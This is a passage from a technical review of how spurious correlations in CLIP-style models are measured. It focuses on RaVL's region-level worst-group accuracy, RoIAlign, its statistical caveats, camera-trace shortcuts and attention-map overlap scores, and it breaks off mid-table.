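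Varma and colleagues use a cluster influence score to investigate which region led to a mistake. They compute it only for classes on which the model does worse when the object is present, which in the example means birds. For each misclassified picture in such a class, RaVL finds the region whose embedding best matches the wrong answer. The score is the share of these pictures in which that region belongs to the cluster. If the flower matched "butterfly" better than the bird did in three of the four misclassified pictures of birds with flowers, the score would be 0.75. RaVL drops clusters with scores below 0.25. A high score shows that the flower resembles the wrong answer, but finding out whether the answer would change without the flower takes an experiment, such as masking it.

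A model can also use regions internally and still receive only an image score. SEG-MIL-CBM, the classifier in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, cuts each picture into segments and calculates a score *g* for every segment and class. It then adds them up,

score of class *y* = Σ α(i, y) × g(i, y)

where the α(i, y) are learned weights that add up to one over the segments. Each term is what one segment contributes to the class score, so the sum also helps to answer which region led to the prediction. But the classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 72.0%, is the lowest accuracy over the usual four groups of whole pictures. That figure doesn't depend on whether the model can tell that a segment of water is water.

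### From a labelled box to a predicted label

Scoring regions requires a test set with a correct label for every box. Varma and colleagues report region scores for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled boxes. Only the scores need these labels, since RaVL can use unlabelled boxes from a program that proposes likely objects. Many datasets don't have box labels. In Object-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays that Varma and colleagues used for another test, twelve radiologists marked foreign objects such as metal clips in clothing, but did not mark the heart. The collection therefore can't be used to compute region scores for both the clips and the heart when the task is to recognise an enlarged heart.

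The model's image encoder, the network that turns pictures into embeddings, first processes the whole picture. A method called RoIAlign (from "region of interest") then extracts an embedding for each box. RoIAlign comes from object detection, where programs have to classify many boxes in the same picture without reprocessing the picture for each one.

Partway through the encoder, the picture has become a coarse grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing what is at that place in the picture and around it. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and the grid has seven columns, so that each column covers 32 pixels. A box from pixel 48 to pixel 112 then runs from 1.5 to 3.5 on the grid. An older method rounded these positions to whole cells, which would move each edge of this box by 16 pixels. RoIAlign keeps the fractions. It divides the box into a fixed number of equal bins and places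 a few sample points in each. At a point (*x*, *y*), it estimates every number in the list from the four surrounding cells:

v(x, y) = Σ v(i, j) × (1 − |x − i|) × (1 − |y − j|)

where (*i*, *j*) is the centre of a cell and distances are in cells. Nearer cells count for more. If a point lies a quarter of the way from a cell with the value 8 to a neighbour with the value 4, and level with both centres, its value is 7. RoIAlign then combines the points in each bin, usually by averaging them. A large box and a small one both give the same number of bins, which the encoder's last layers can turn into one embedding.

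This embedding is in the same space as the model's text embeddings, so the last step is ordinary zero-shot classification. For COCO, Varma and colleagues used texts such as "a photo of a" followed by the label. If f(r) is the embedding of box *r*, g(l) the text embedding for label *l*, and *L* the set of labels that compete, then

predicted label of r = the l in L for which g(l) is closest to f(r)

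The model's answer is correct if the predicted label is the one that the dataset gives for that box.

### The two scores and the gaps in their definition

Region overall accuracy pools all the boxes:

region overall accuracy = correctly labelled boxes / all boxes

For region worst-group accuracy, the evaluator sorts the boxes into groups. If a group *h* has *n*(h) boxes and the model labels *c*(h) of them correctly, then

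region worst-group accuracy = min over all h of c(h) / n(h)

Worst-group accuracy for image regions is the lowest accuracy among groups of boxes, just as for whole images it is the lowest among groups of images. Splitting a group of boxes therefore can't raise it, and small groups tend to make it too low.

Varma and colleagues describe the calculation in one sentence, saying that they classify the region embeddings and compare the results with the region labels. The paper does not define the groups *h* or the competing labels *L*, so anyone reproducing the scores would have to consult the accompanying code.

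The choice matters a lot in the butterfly example. Each animal and each flower has one box, which makes 150 boxes. Suppose the model chooses among "butterfly", "bird" and "flower" for every box and gives these answers.

| Picture | Animal boxes labelled correctly | Flower boxes labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly with flower | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Butterfly alone | 23 of 25 | no flower |
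| Bird with flower | 23 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Bird alone | 24 of 25 | no flower |

The model is right about 48 of 50 butterflies, 47 of 50 birds and only 15 of 50 flowers. It reads the other 35 flowers as butterflies. The same model could receive any of these scores:

| How the evaluator groups the boxes | Competing labels | Region overall | Region worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By box label | All three | 73.3% | 30% (flowers) |
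| By box label and picture group | All three | 73.3% | 28% (flowers beside birds) |
| By picture group only | All three | 73.3% | 60% (boxes from pictures of birds with flowers) |
| By box label, without flower boxes | All three | 95.0% | 94% (birds) |
| By box label | Butterfly and bird only | 63.3% to 66.7% | 0% (flowers) |

Counting the flower boxes lowers region worst-group accuracy from 94% to 30%. The 94% score measures whether the model recognises the animals, which it does well even when a flower is present, but reflects almost nothing about how it classifies the flowers. Including these boxes is also reasonable, but the score then measures mainly whether the model can tell a flower from a butterfly.

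The last row can be ruled out for RaVL, at least as a general rule. RaVL's discovery step compares regions only with the texts of the picture's classes. If the region scores were computed the same way, no flower could receive its correct label, and a separate group of flower boxes would always score 0%. The averages that Varma and colleagues report are well above that. Grouping by picture would still be possible with only two competing labels, because the correctly labelled animals would lift each group above zero.

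Varma and colleagues also require the region labels in their test sets to include the spurious object. This fits a score that counts flower boxes, but they need those labels anyway to check whether RaVL found the right object. The most natural reading is probably that the score groups boxes by label, with every box label as a candidate, but the published figures fit other readings too.

The score depends partly on how many labels compete. Adding a label can make a correct answer wrong if the new label's text is closer to the box than the correct label's text. It can make a wrong answer correct only for boxes whose correct label is the new one, as adding "flower" does for 15 of the flowers in the example. Random guessing would be right for half the boxes with two labels and a tenth with ten. Varma and colleagues used two to five image classes in each COCO test, but a COCO photograph can contain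 many other kinds of object. A region score is therefore hard to compare with an image score, even for the same model and photographs, unless the same labels compete in both.

Pooling the boxes also gives more weight to pictures with more boxes. A photograph of a crowd could have twenty boxes and so count twenty times as much as a portrait with one. Every picture would count equally if the share of correct boxes were computed for each picture and then averaged. In the butterfly example, this would give 78.5% instead of 73.3%.

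### Right about the picture and wrong about the flower

The model classifies 18 of the 25 flowers beside birds as butterflies, but it labels only four of the pictures "butterfly". This can happen because a picture's embedding depends on the bird as well as the flower. If we simplify by treating that embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of the two boxes, the picture's similarity to each class text is the same weighted sum of the boxes' similarities to that text, up to a scaling factor shared by all classes. The table shows invented similarities for pictures in which the bird has a weight of 40% and the flower 60%.

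| | "Bird" | "Butterfly" | "Flower" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird box | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 | Bird |
| Pale flower box | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | Butterfly |
| Picture of the bird and the pale flower | 0.240 | 0.234 | not a class | Bird |
| Red flower box | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Flower |
| Picture of the bird and the red flower | 0.228 | 0.240 | not a class | Butterfly |

The model misclassifies the pale flower, scoring "butterfly" 0.07 higher than "bird". But it scores "bird" 0.12 higher on the bird, which is enough to label the whole picture "bird" even though the bird has less weight than the flower. The label would change if the bird's weight fell below about 37%, as it might well if the bird were small or distant.

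A region score can reveal a weakness before it affects the image score. A misread flower can matter even when the picture still gets the right label, much as reliance on the spurious attribute in the toy model discussed earlier did no harm on clear pictures but considerable harm on noisy ones. If blur reduced the bird's lead from 0.12 to 0.10, the model would label the picture with the pale flower "butterfly".

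The red flower is a more serious problem for the region score. The model labels both the flower and the bird correctly, so both boxes count as successes, yet it labels the whole picture "butterfly". The flower's embedding is much closer to "butterfly" than to "bird", but the region score doesn't show this because "flower" is also a region class and is the closest match. Whole pictures have no "flower" class. A model could therefore have a region worst-group accuracy of 100% and still mislabel whole pictures because of a shortcut. The difference between the flower's similarities to "butterfly" and "bird" better indicates how the flower affects the picture's label, and it doesn't depend on which label the flower box receives.

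Region accuracy also doesn't depend on which wrong label the model assigned. If the model had labeled 18 of the misclassified flowers as butterflies and 17 as birds, both region scores would be unchanged, but the errors would suggest a general difficulty with flowers rather than a link to butterflies. That difficulty might come from the label texts. In RaVL's tests, fine-tuning changed only the image encoder, so the embedding of the text "flower" stayed fixed while the embeddings of the flower regions could move. An evaluator can check for a learned link by comparing the wrong labels from before and after fine-tuning. An increase in flowers labeled as butterflies would be much better evidence of a learned correlation than the accuracy alone.

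Real encoders don't simply add up the regions. Their last layers can give a region more or less weight depending on the rest of the image, and some of the image lies outside every box. The calculation fits SEG-MIL-CBM more closely because that model was deliberately built to add up segment scores.

### What a box embedding contains

A box's score is supposed to reflect the object in the box. With RoIAlign, however, the encoder processes the whole image before the box is applied, and each grid cell draws on a wide area. The cells inside a bird's box therefore also contain some information about the flower next to it. In the example, the model recognises all 25 butterflies beside flowers but only 23 of the 25 that are alone. If a larger sample showed the same difference, the flowers might be helping the model label the butterfly boxes. The region score would then be affected by the same shortcut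 as the image score.

Boxes can also overlap. In one of the COCO tests by Varma and colleagues, the class is "couch" and the spurious object is a person. The box around an occupied couch is likely to include much of the person sitting on it. No method of extracting the embedding can separate the two using only the box, though an outline of the couch could.

An evaluator could exclude the surroundings by cropping the picture to the box and running the encoder on the crop alone. But developers train most of these encoders on whole photographs, in which objects have surroundings. The model may mislabel a tightly cropped bird, enlarged to fill the frame, because the crop differs from the training images and not because the model relies on flowers. RoIAlign reduces this problem because the encoder's earlier layers still process an ordinary picture, but its last layers receive only the bins from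 one box instead of the whole grid. Removing context thus partly conflicts with keeping the input similar to the training images.

Comparing models on the same boxes helps, because any difficulty with isolated regions affects all of them to some extent, though it may not affect them equally. RaVL's fine-tuning uses region embeddings, pulling some closer to the correct class text and pushing spurious ones away from it. The versions of standard training and group DRO that Varma and colleagues adapted for comparison use embeddings of whole images. RaVL's models have therefore been trained on a task very close to the region test, which could explain part of any advantage they have on it. A fairer control might be a model trained on region embeddings in the same way, but with randomly chosen regions treated as spurious.

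To measure the effect of context, an evaluator can compare boxes with the same label in different surroundings, such as birds with and without flowers. This requires grouping boxes by the surrounding picture as well as by label. The comparison works best if the birds are otherwise alike, which is easier to arrange with composite images than with photographs.

Some core features don't fit into a box. For example, doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. RoIAlign gives a large heart and a small one the same number of bins, so the embedding of a box around the heart may lose much of the information needed for the diagnosis. A model could do badly on such boxes even if it used the core feature to classify the whole X-ray correctly.

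### Several boxes from one picture

The standard error formula for accuracy assumes that test examples are independent. Boxes from the same image share lighting, sharpness and often the kind of scene, and with RoIAlign they also share a feature map, so a model that misclassifies one flower in a dim photograph will probably misclassify the others.

Suppose that each picture contributes *m* boxes to a group and that the correlation between their results is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. A group of *n* boxes then provides about as much information as

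n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent boxes. Take a group of 50 flowers of which the model labels 30% correctly. With one flower in each of 50 pictures, the standard error is 6.5 points. With five flowers in each of ten pictures and ρ = 0.5, the 50 boxes are worth about 17 independent ones, and the standard error is 11.2 points. The number of boxes can therefore make a region score look more precise than it is.

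A standard remedy is to resample pictures rather than boxes. The evaluator draws a new set of pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, keeps all the boxes in each, and recalculates the score. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies. This method doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but it needs a reasonable number of different pictures in every group. In the butterfly example, no picture has two boxes with the same label, so the problem affects overall region accuracy but not the separate accuracies for butterflies, birds and flowers.

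### Cues that have no box

Region scores are least useful for cues that cover the whole picture, such as brightness. A model that associates darkness with "bird" might mistake flowers in dark pictures for birds, which would lower region accuracy for flowers. The flower would then seem to be the cue, although the model was actually relying on the darkness.

Some of these cues are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can correlate with the subject of a picture, because people photograph different things in different ways. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

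To test whether networks use such traces, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 settings of JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. They randomly assigned one setting to each class, then varied the share of pictures that received their class's setting rather than a random one. As this share rose, a picture's JPEG setting became easier to predict from the network's embedding. When the link between setting and class was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression to recognise the class.

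They found a similar effect with the training method used for CLIP, the kind of model that region scores are for. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which the link between the camera data and the subject was weaker than, equal to or stronger than in the full collection. They then used the networks to search for a picture of the same thing as a given picture, but taken with another kind of camera. In one test, the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the given picture, and in the other they came from a different kind. The gap in success between the two tests was consistently largest for the networks trained on the set with the strongest link.

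Camera traces such as compression artifacts affect objects and background alike, so no box can isolate them. Cropping an image to a region removes the rest of the scene but keeps the artifacts. Even a perfect region score on pictures from one camera therefore would not measure whether a model relies on camera traces.

The evaluator can still record the camera or compression setting for each picture and group the boxes by it. One group might be all the bird boxes from heavily compressed photographs. This would detect the problem, but so would grouping whole pictures by the same label, which requires no boxes. Another option is to change the cue, for example by recompressing every test picture and counting how many answers change.

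Remedies for these cues also act on the whole picture. Stojnić and colleagues found that training on pictures with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey made a network much less sensitive to traces of both processing and cameras. They report that the benefits of a remedy extend to traces it did not target. For example, targeting JPEG compression alone also changed sensitivity to other traces. They contrast this with the Whac-A-Mole pattern that Li and colleagues found for visible cues. The difference may be because the traces depend on the same fine detail in the pixels, whereas a background and an object beside a car are separate things to learn.

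## What the image and region scores showed when reported together

Varma and colleagues planted a spurious correlation in the data used to fine-tune CLIP. They tried six ways of fine-tuning and measured each resulting model's overall and worst-group accuracy on both whole images and regions.

### Planting a correlation and checking that the model learned it

Each test, or "evaluation setting", pairs one spurious object with one class. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), the object is always a red rectangle, and the class is one of ten, such as "nine". For COCO photographs, the researchers chose both from the dataset's labelled objects, as in the earlier example of people and couches. They then sampled a fine-tuning set in which the object and class tend to occur together, and a test set in which they are unrelated. The captions for the digits and clothing name only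 the class, but COCO's own captions may also mention the spurious object.

The researchers made 620 fine-tuning sets, 520 of them from COCO, and fine-tuned CLIP on each one three times with different random seeds. They used two versions of CLIP, RN50 and RN101, whose image encoders are residual networks with 50 and 101 layers.

A model does not always learn a planted correlation. To decide whether it had, the researchers calculated two differences in accuracy on whole test pictures:

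ε₁ = accuracy on the planted class with the object − accuracy on it without the object

ε₂ = the largest value, among the other classes, of accuracy without the object − accuracy with it

In the earlier butterfly example, both differences are 12 points. A setting passed only if both differences exceeded 10 points for all three seeds. The table shows how many settings passed, assuming the researchers tried every fine-tuning set with both encoders.

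| Pictures | Encoder | Settings tried | Settings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | RN50 | 300 | 129 (43%) |
| Digits and clothing | RN101 | 300 | 162 (54%) |
| COCO | RN50 | 1,560 | 171 (11%) |
| COCO | RN101 | 1,560 | 192 (12%) |

These add up to the 654 models that Varma and colleagues report. They kept or dropped all three seeds for each combination of fine-tuning set and encoder, so the models come from 218 combinations.

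The researchers kept only settings whose models were much less accurate on some conflicting pictures, so low image worst-group accuracy under standard fine-tuning is partly a result of that selection. They would have dropped a model that relied on the object without losing accuracy, as the toy model did on clear pictures. They did not use region scores to choose the settings.

### How often RaVL found the planted object

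RaVL's discovery step returns one top-ranked cluster of regions. Varma and colleagues measured Precision@10, the share of the ten regions closest to that cluster's centre that contained the planted object. RaVL averaged 61.8% across all 654 settings, compared with 21.2% for regions in random order and 20.0% for Spurious-Aware Detection. The reported 191% improvement over the "closest baseline" is the relative increase from 21.2% to 61.8%, so that baseline was random order.

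RaVL did better when the model had learned a stronger spurious correlation. In the 168 settings where ε₁ and ε₂ both exceeded 40 points, its precision was 91.1%, compared with 42.0% for Spurious-Aware Detection. COCO was harder, and RaVL averaged 46.0% there with RN50 at the ordinary threshold of 10 points. Ranking clusters only by the weighted accuracy gap gave 40.9%, and removing the weights as well gave 21.2%, so most of the benefit came from giving less weight to gaps based on few images. On COCO, all the methods used the dataset's own bounding boxes without their labels, and these boxes are probably cleaner than ones a program would produce.

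Varma and colleagues also ran the discovery step on 12 publicly available models in which they had not planted any spurious correlations. CLIP's accuracy on fast-food restaurants was 48.2 points higher when the picture contained shop signs with text. A medical version of CLIP was 15.3 points more accurate on enlarged hearts when the X-ray showed metal clips. They take the nonzero gaps as evidence that all 12 models had learned spurious correlations. This is weak evidence, because the gap is a sum of absolute differences and chance alone will almost always make it larger than zero.

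The difference of 0.153 for metal clips, for example, can't have had a weight above 0.27, because the largest weighted gap for that model was 0.041. The published accuracies imply that another neural network, which produced the labels, labeled about 110 of the 489 X-rays as showing an enlarged heart. A weight of 0.27 would put at most about 15 of those 110 on the smaller side of the comparison, so the 15.3-point difference has a standard error of about ten points.

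### Six ways of fine-tuning

The accuracy comparison covers only COCO. *Standard fine-tuning* uses CLIP's usual loss, which pulls each picture towards its own caption. *Upsampling* uses the same loss but samples pictures from rare groups more often. *VL-ERM* also upsamples and adds a loss for classifying pictures by their similarity to the class texts, so despite its name it is not the plain standard training discussed earlier. *VL-GDRO* replaces that added loss with the one from group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group. *Spurious-Aware Mitigation* adds two losses that compare the embeddings of different pictures.

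Upsampling, VL-ERM and VL-GDRO all need group labels, which came from RaVL's discovery step. When that step was wrong, the groups were wrong too. COCO's training pictures have object labels, so a version of group DRO with correct groups could have provided a useful reference point.

*RaVL* adds two losses computed on regions. It reads each picture's class from the caption and divides the picture's regions into those that match the suspected spurious cluster and the rest. In simplified notation, the first loss is

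−log [ s(R, y) / ( Σ s(R, k) + P ) ]

where *R* is the set of regions outside the suspected cluster, *y* is the picture's class, and the sum runs over the classes *k* in the current batch of training pictures. The term s(R, k) is the exponential of the highest similarity between any region in *R* and the text for class *k*, divided by 0.07. The penalty *P* adds up the same kind of exponential for every suspected region in the batch, using whichever class text is closest to it.

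In the invented example of the bird and the pale flower, the bird box has a similarity of 0.30 to "bird" and 0.18 to "butterfly", and the flower box has a similarity of 0.27 to "butterfly". If the batch contained only those two classes and that one suspected region, the loss would be 0.61. If training lowered the flower box's similarity to both class texts to 0.10, the loss would fall to 0.21. This would also correct the flower's region label, because its similarity of 0.25 to "flower" would now be higher than its similarity to "bird" or "butterfly".

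The second loss makes a similar comparison between regions, so that the region showing the bird matches "bird" better than the suspected regions and regions from pictures of other classes do. The total loss gives CLIP's usual loss a weight of 0.8 and the region losses a weight of 0.2.

### The four scores on COCO

Varma and colleagues reported accuracies for the settings where discovery had worked. In 192 of the 363 COCO settings, at least seven of the ten regions contained the planted object, and in 106 of those at least nine did. The 192 include both encoders, and the number kept for RN101 is the same only by coincidence. These are the averages for the 106 settings.

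| Method | Image overall | Image worst group | Region overall | Region worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 64.6% | 31.0% | 72.9% | 47.4% |
| Upsampling | 66.7% | 37.7% | 74.7% | 52.8% |
| VL-ERM | 68.7% | 30.9% | 75.9% | 50.6% |
| VL-GDRO | 68.8% | 31.1% | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| Spurious-Aware | 69.2% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 50.5% |
| RaVL | 70.2% | 40.8% | 79.5% | 58.5% |

RaVL has the highest average on all four scores. Four of the other methods are nearly tied on image worst-group accuracy, between 30.7% and 31.1%. On region worst-group accuracy, VL-ERM, VL-GDRO and Spurious-Aware are more than three points ahead of standard fine-tuning. The region score seems to reflect an improvement that doesn't appear in the image score.

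The results for the two encoders suggest a different explanation.

| Method | RN50, image worst group | RN50, region worst group | RN101, image worst group | RN101, region worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.0% | 51.8% | 27.6% | 44.4% |
| Upsampling | 38.0% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 53.2% |
| VL-ERM | 28.9% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 54.0% |
| VL-GDRO | 29.6% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 54.1% |
| Spurious-Aware | 28.2% | 45.2% | 32.4% | 53.9% |
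| RaVL | 38.6% | 56.5% | 42.2% | 59.8% |

VL-ERM, VL-GDRO and Spurious-Aware all did worse than standard fine-tuning when the encoder was RN50, by six to eight points on images and about as much on regions. With RN101 they did better on both, by nearly five points on images and nearly ten on regions. The published averages imply that about 40% of the 106 settings used RN50. In that proportion, the losses and gains on images cancel almost exactly, while the larger gain on regions leaves a positive average. The image scores did differ between these methods, but averaging over the two encoders hid the differences.

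For RN50, all six methods ranked in the same order on the image and region worst-group scores. This agreement with the established measure supports the region score, but it also means the region score added little to the RN50 ranking.

### Where the two scores disagree

With RN101, the clearest change of order from image to region scores is between upsampling and VL-GDRO. Upsampling leads by 5.4 points on images (37.5% against 32.1%) but trails by 0.9 points on regions (53.2% against 54.1%). The same reversal appears in the larger set of 192 settings, where upsampling leads by 3.5 points on images and trails by 0.3 on regions. The two scores therefore differ mostly in the size of the gap, with upsampling clearly better than VL-GDRO on images and about equal on regions.

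VL-GDRO may recognise objects better while relying more on the spurious ones. With RN101, its overall accuracy is higher than upsampling's on both images (70.5% against 67.8%) and regions (76.8% against 75.0%). In Park and colleagues' formula, it might have increased the core term *C* without reducing the spurious term *S* enough. A box contains less of the surrounding scene than the whole picture, so better recognition would probably raise the region score more than the image score. This explanation would fit the numbers, but nobody has tested it.

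The disagreements are larger where the planted link was strongest. The table uses settings from the 106 in which both accuracy differences exceeded the threshold shown.

| Encoder and threshold | Method | Image worst group | Region worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN101, 30 points | Standard fine-tuning | 17.3% | 35.1% |
| RN101, 30 points | VL-GDRO | 16.6% | 45.3% |
| RN50, 40 points | Standard fine-tuning | 26.0% | 39.5% |
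| RN50, 40 points | VL-GDRO | 26.4% | 28.2% |

With both encoders, VL-GDRO is within a point of standard fine-tuning on images, but on regions it is ten points better with RN101 and eleven points worse with RN50. The mix of encoders can't be the cause of these region differences. The paper does not say how many settings these averages cover, but the number is probably small, since no RN101 setting in this set passed the 40-point threshold.

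For RN50 in the 192 settings, RaVL also leads upsampling by more on regions (55.4% to 51.0%) than on images (36.9% to 36.7%). The 192 settings include the 106, so the averages for the other 86, in which seven or eight of the ten regions contained the planted object, can be calculated.

| Regions with the planted object | RaVL, image worst group | Upsampling, image worst group | RaVL, region worst group | Upsampling, region worst group |
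|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or ten of ten (106 settings) | 40.8% | 37.7% | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| Seven or eight of ten (86 settings) | 37.0% | 37.9% | 56.9% | 51.5% |

When discovery was slightly less accurate, RaVL lost its lead on images and fell about one point behind upsampling, but its lead on regions stayed at about five and a half points. If the region lead came mainly from weakening the planted link, it would probably have shrunk along with the image lead. It hardly changed, which suggests that much of it comes from training on regions itself. The control proposed in the previous section, a model trained on randomly chosen regions, would help to settle this.

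### How large the gains are

Varma and colleagues report that RaVL improves on the nearest competitor, upsampling, by up to 8.2% in image worst-group accuracy and 10.8% in region worst-group accuracy. These percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are 3.1 points on images (40.8 − 37.7) and 5.7 points on regions (58.5 − 52.8). In the 192 settings, the lead is 1.3 points on images and 5.6 on regions. Compared with standard fine-tuning, RaVL gained 9.8 points on images and 11.1 on regions in the 106 settings.

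Even at the best image worst-group accuracy, about six in ten images in the worst group were misclassified. The COCO tests had two to five classes, so random guessing would be right 20% to 50% of the time. RaVL reduced the damage from the planted correlations but was far from removing it.

Region worst-group accuracy is 15 to 20 points higher than image worst-group accuracy for every method. This gap does not show that the models use fewer shortcuts on regions, because the two tasks may have different competing labels and different groups, and a box usually shows one object where an image shows several. Selecting only settings with large accuracy gaps on whole images also directly lowered the image scores. In the butterfly example, which was not selected this way, region worst-group accuracy could be above or far below the image score, depending on which boxes counted.

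### How much weight the results can bear

The paper reports accuracies only for settings in which RaVL's discovery step succeeded, which excludes 47% of the COCO settings. In the excluded settings, RaVL's loss would push the wrong regions away from the class texts, perhaps including the object that defines the class, and methods that use RaVL's groups would also perform worse. Standard fine-tuning would be unaffected, so its disadvantage would probably shrink. Someone using RaVL on a new dataset can't calculate Precision@10 without already knowing the spurious object, but could look at the regions in the top cluster to get some idea of whether discovery had worked.

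For each setting, the paper also seems to use the same labelled test set to select the setting, find the spurious object and compute the final scores. Some of the improvement could therefore be specific to those images. A separate test set would have ruled this out. Training with three seeds doesn't, because all three models are scored on the same images.

The accuracy tables contain averages without any measure of uncertainty. In the checklist that accompanies the published version, Varma and colleagues mention 95% confidence intervals only for two charts of discovery results. As a rough illustration, if the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 10 points across settings, the average difference over 106 independent settings would have a standard error of about 1.0 point. But settings that differ only in their seed share their training data, and the 106 could come from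 as few as 36 combinations of fine-tuning set and encoder. If the seeds added no information, the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

RaVL's 5.7-point lead on regions would be convincing under either assumption, and its 3.1-point lead on images somewhat less convincing. For RN101 alone, with roughly 64 settings, the standard error would be between 1.2 and 2.1 points. Upsampling's lead over VL-GDRO on images would then probably be real, while VL-GDRO's 0.9-point lead on regions could easily be due to chance. The standard deviation in this calculation is invented, so confirming any of this would require the individual results.

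### Later work

A short search in October 2026 found no later paper that reports region worst-group accuracy, but it did not cover every paper that cites RaVL. The comparison between the two worst-group scores therefore seems to depend on one study, which used two encoders from the same family and one collection of photographs.

Later papers on related problems have used other measures. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which cites RaVL, masks groups of pixels and measures how CLIP's output changes. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts whole pictures by whether they contain the object and the background cue, and evaluates models on Waterbirds and on tests of whether they mention objects that are not in the picture. *Beyond Mean Foils* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined regions that a masking method had selected as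 evidence for a class in CLIP. Some of these regions overlapped the right object and contributed more to its class than to the average competing class. Between 41% and 65% of those did not contribute more to the object's class than to its strongest competitor.

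## Other tests of which part of an image a prediction depends on

A prediction depends on a part of an image if changing that part would change the prediction. Neither accuracy score tests this. Image worst-group accuracy is based on a model's answers on different pictures, such as landbirds on water and on land, which may differ in more than the background. Region worst-group accuracy measures whether the model can label each box, but a model can label every box correctly and still get the whole picture wrong, as in the earlier example of the red flower.

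Two other kinds of tests examine more directly which parts of an image a prediction depends on. Attention maps use values inside the network to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. Interventions change part of the image, or block it inside the network, to test how this affects the prediction.

### Measuring the overlap of attention maps

Serianni and colleagues designed their score, Attention-IoU, to distinguish between causes that can produce the same group accuracy, such as a model using the whole background or just a ship in it. They make their maps with Grad-CAM, a widely used method. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in each grid's values would change the class score, then adds up the grids using those amounts as weights.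 The resulting map has high values where the image contains patterns that affect the score.

To compare two maps, Serianni and colleagues first rescale each so that its values add up to one. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the rescaled values in cell *i*, then

Attention-IoU = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ ((*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ) / 2)²

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The name refers to intersection over union, a standard measure of overlap between two outlines. The formula extends this measure to maps with many shades. The *mask score* compares a map with the true outline of a feature, such as the bird. The *heatmap score* compares the map for one attribute with the map for another, such as blond hair and gender. Both scores are averages over the test pictures.

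Values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. If one map is spread evenly over an area and the other evenly over a fraction *r* of that area, the formula gives 4 / (3 + 1/*r*). If a bird fills a fifth of the image, a map spread evenly over the whole image has a mask score of 0.5, and so does a map spread evenly over only a fifth of the bird, such as its head. A score of 0.5 could therefore come from a network that uses the entire scene or from one that uses only part of the core feature.

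Serianni and colleagues tested the mask score on the versions of Waterbirds described earlier. As the share of training birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Worst-group accuracy lost 74% of its starting value and the mask score lost 42%, although the paper describes the two falls as almost exactly proportional. Both scores fell as expected, which supports the mask score as a measure of reliance in a simple dataset with one planted cue. Exact proportionality would not have meant much, because zero means something different on each scale. A map spread evenly over the picture would still score 0.42 if the bird filled about 15% of it.

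### Blond hair, wavy hair and eyeglasses

Serianni and colleagues tested faces using a subset of CelebA with outlines of features such as the hair, nose and mouth. Across 17 attributes with a matching outline, they found no strong relationship between the mask score and worst-group accuracy. Lipstick, for example, had fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low mask score for the mouth. They suggest that the networks were using other signs of gender, which is closely correlated with wearing lipstick in this dataset.

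Blond and wavy hair occupy the same part of the picture, and the networks' predictions for them had similar correlations with their predictions for gender (0.34 and 0.37). But the heatmap score with gender was higher for blond hair (0.72) than for wavy hair (0.65), mainly because the networks responded more to the area around the eyes when predicting blond hair. This difference is modest, given that scores for the other attributes ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick.

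The researchers then weakened the link with gender in the training set by changing the proportions of the groups. The overlap with the gender map shrank for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair. They infer that blond hair and gender may share a confounder, an unrecorded feature related to both. Alternatively, the networks may use the same part of the image for two purposes, as eyebrows, for instance, could help to indicate both hair colour and gender. Serianni and colleagues suggest that rebalancing the groups might work poorly for blond hair because of the confounder. There is little sign of this in worst-group accuracy, which group DRO raised sharply on CelebA.

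An attention map shows where a network finds evidence but not whether that evidence is a colour, a shape or a texture, as Serianni and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the heatmap score between eyeglasses and gender was 0.86, although their correlation was only 0.26. To find out why, the researchers trained separate networks to recognise gender on faces with glasses and on faces without them. On faces with glasses, the gender map moved from the eyes to the mouth. The researchers concluded that the original networks had used different features in the same place for the two attributes, rather than the shortcut that the heatmap score alone would have suggested.

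### Maps that miss a cue or mark the wrong one

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on networks whose shortcuts they knew. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if adding it moved more than 85% of those pictures into the cue's class, and as normal if every cue they tested moved fewer than 10%.

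They then compared maps from both kinds of network with an ideal map that marked only the cue. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images, and they treat values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for dog photographs with the tag. All four methods estimate how strongly each pixel affects the class score.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
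|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
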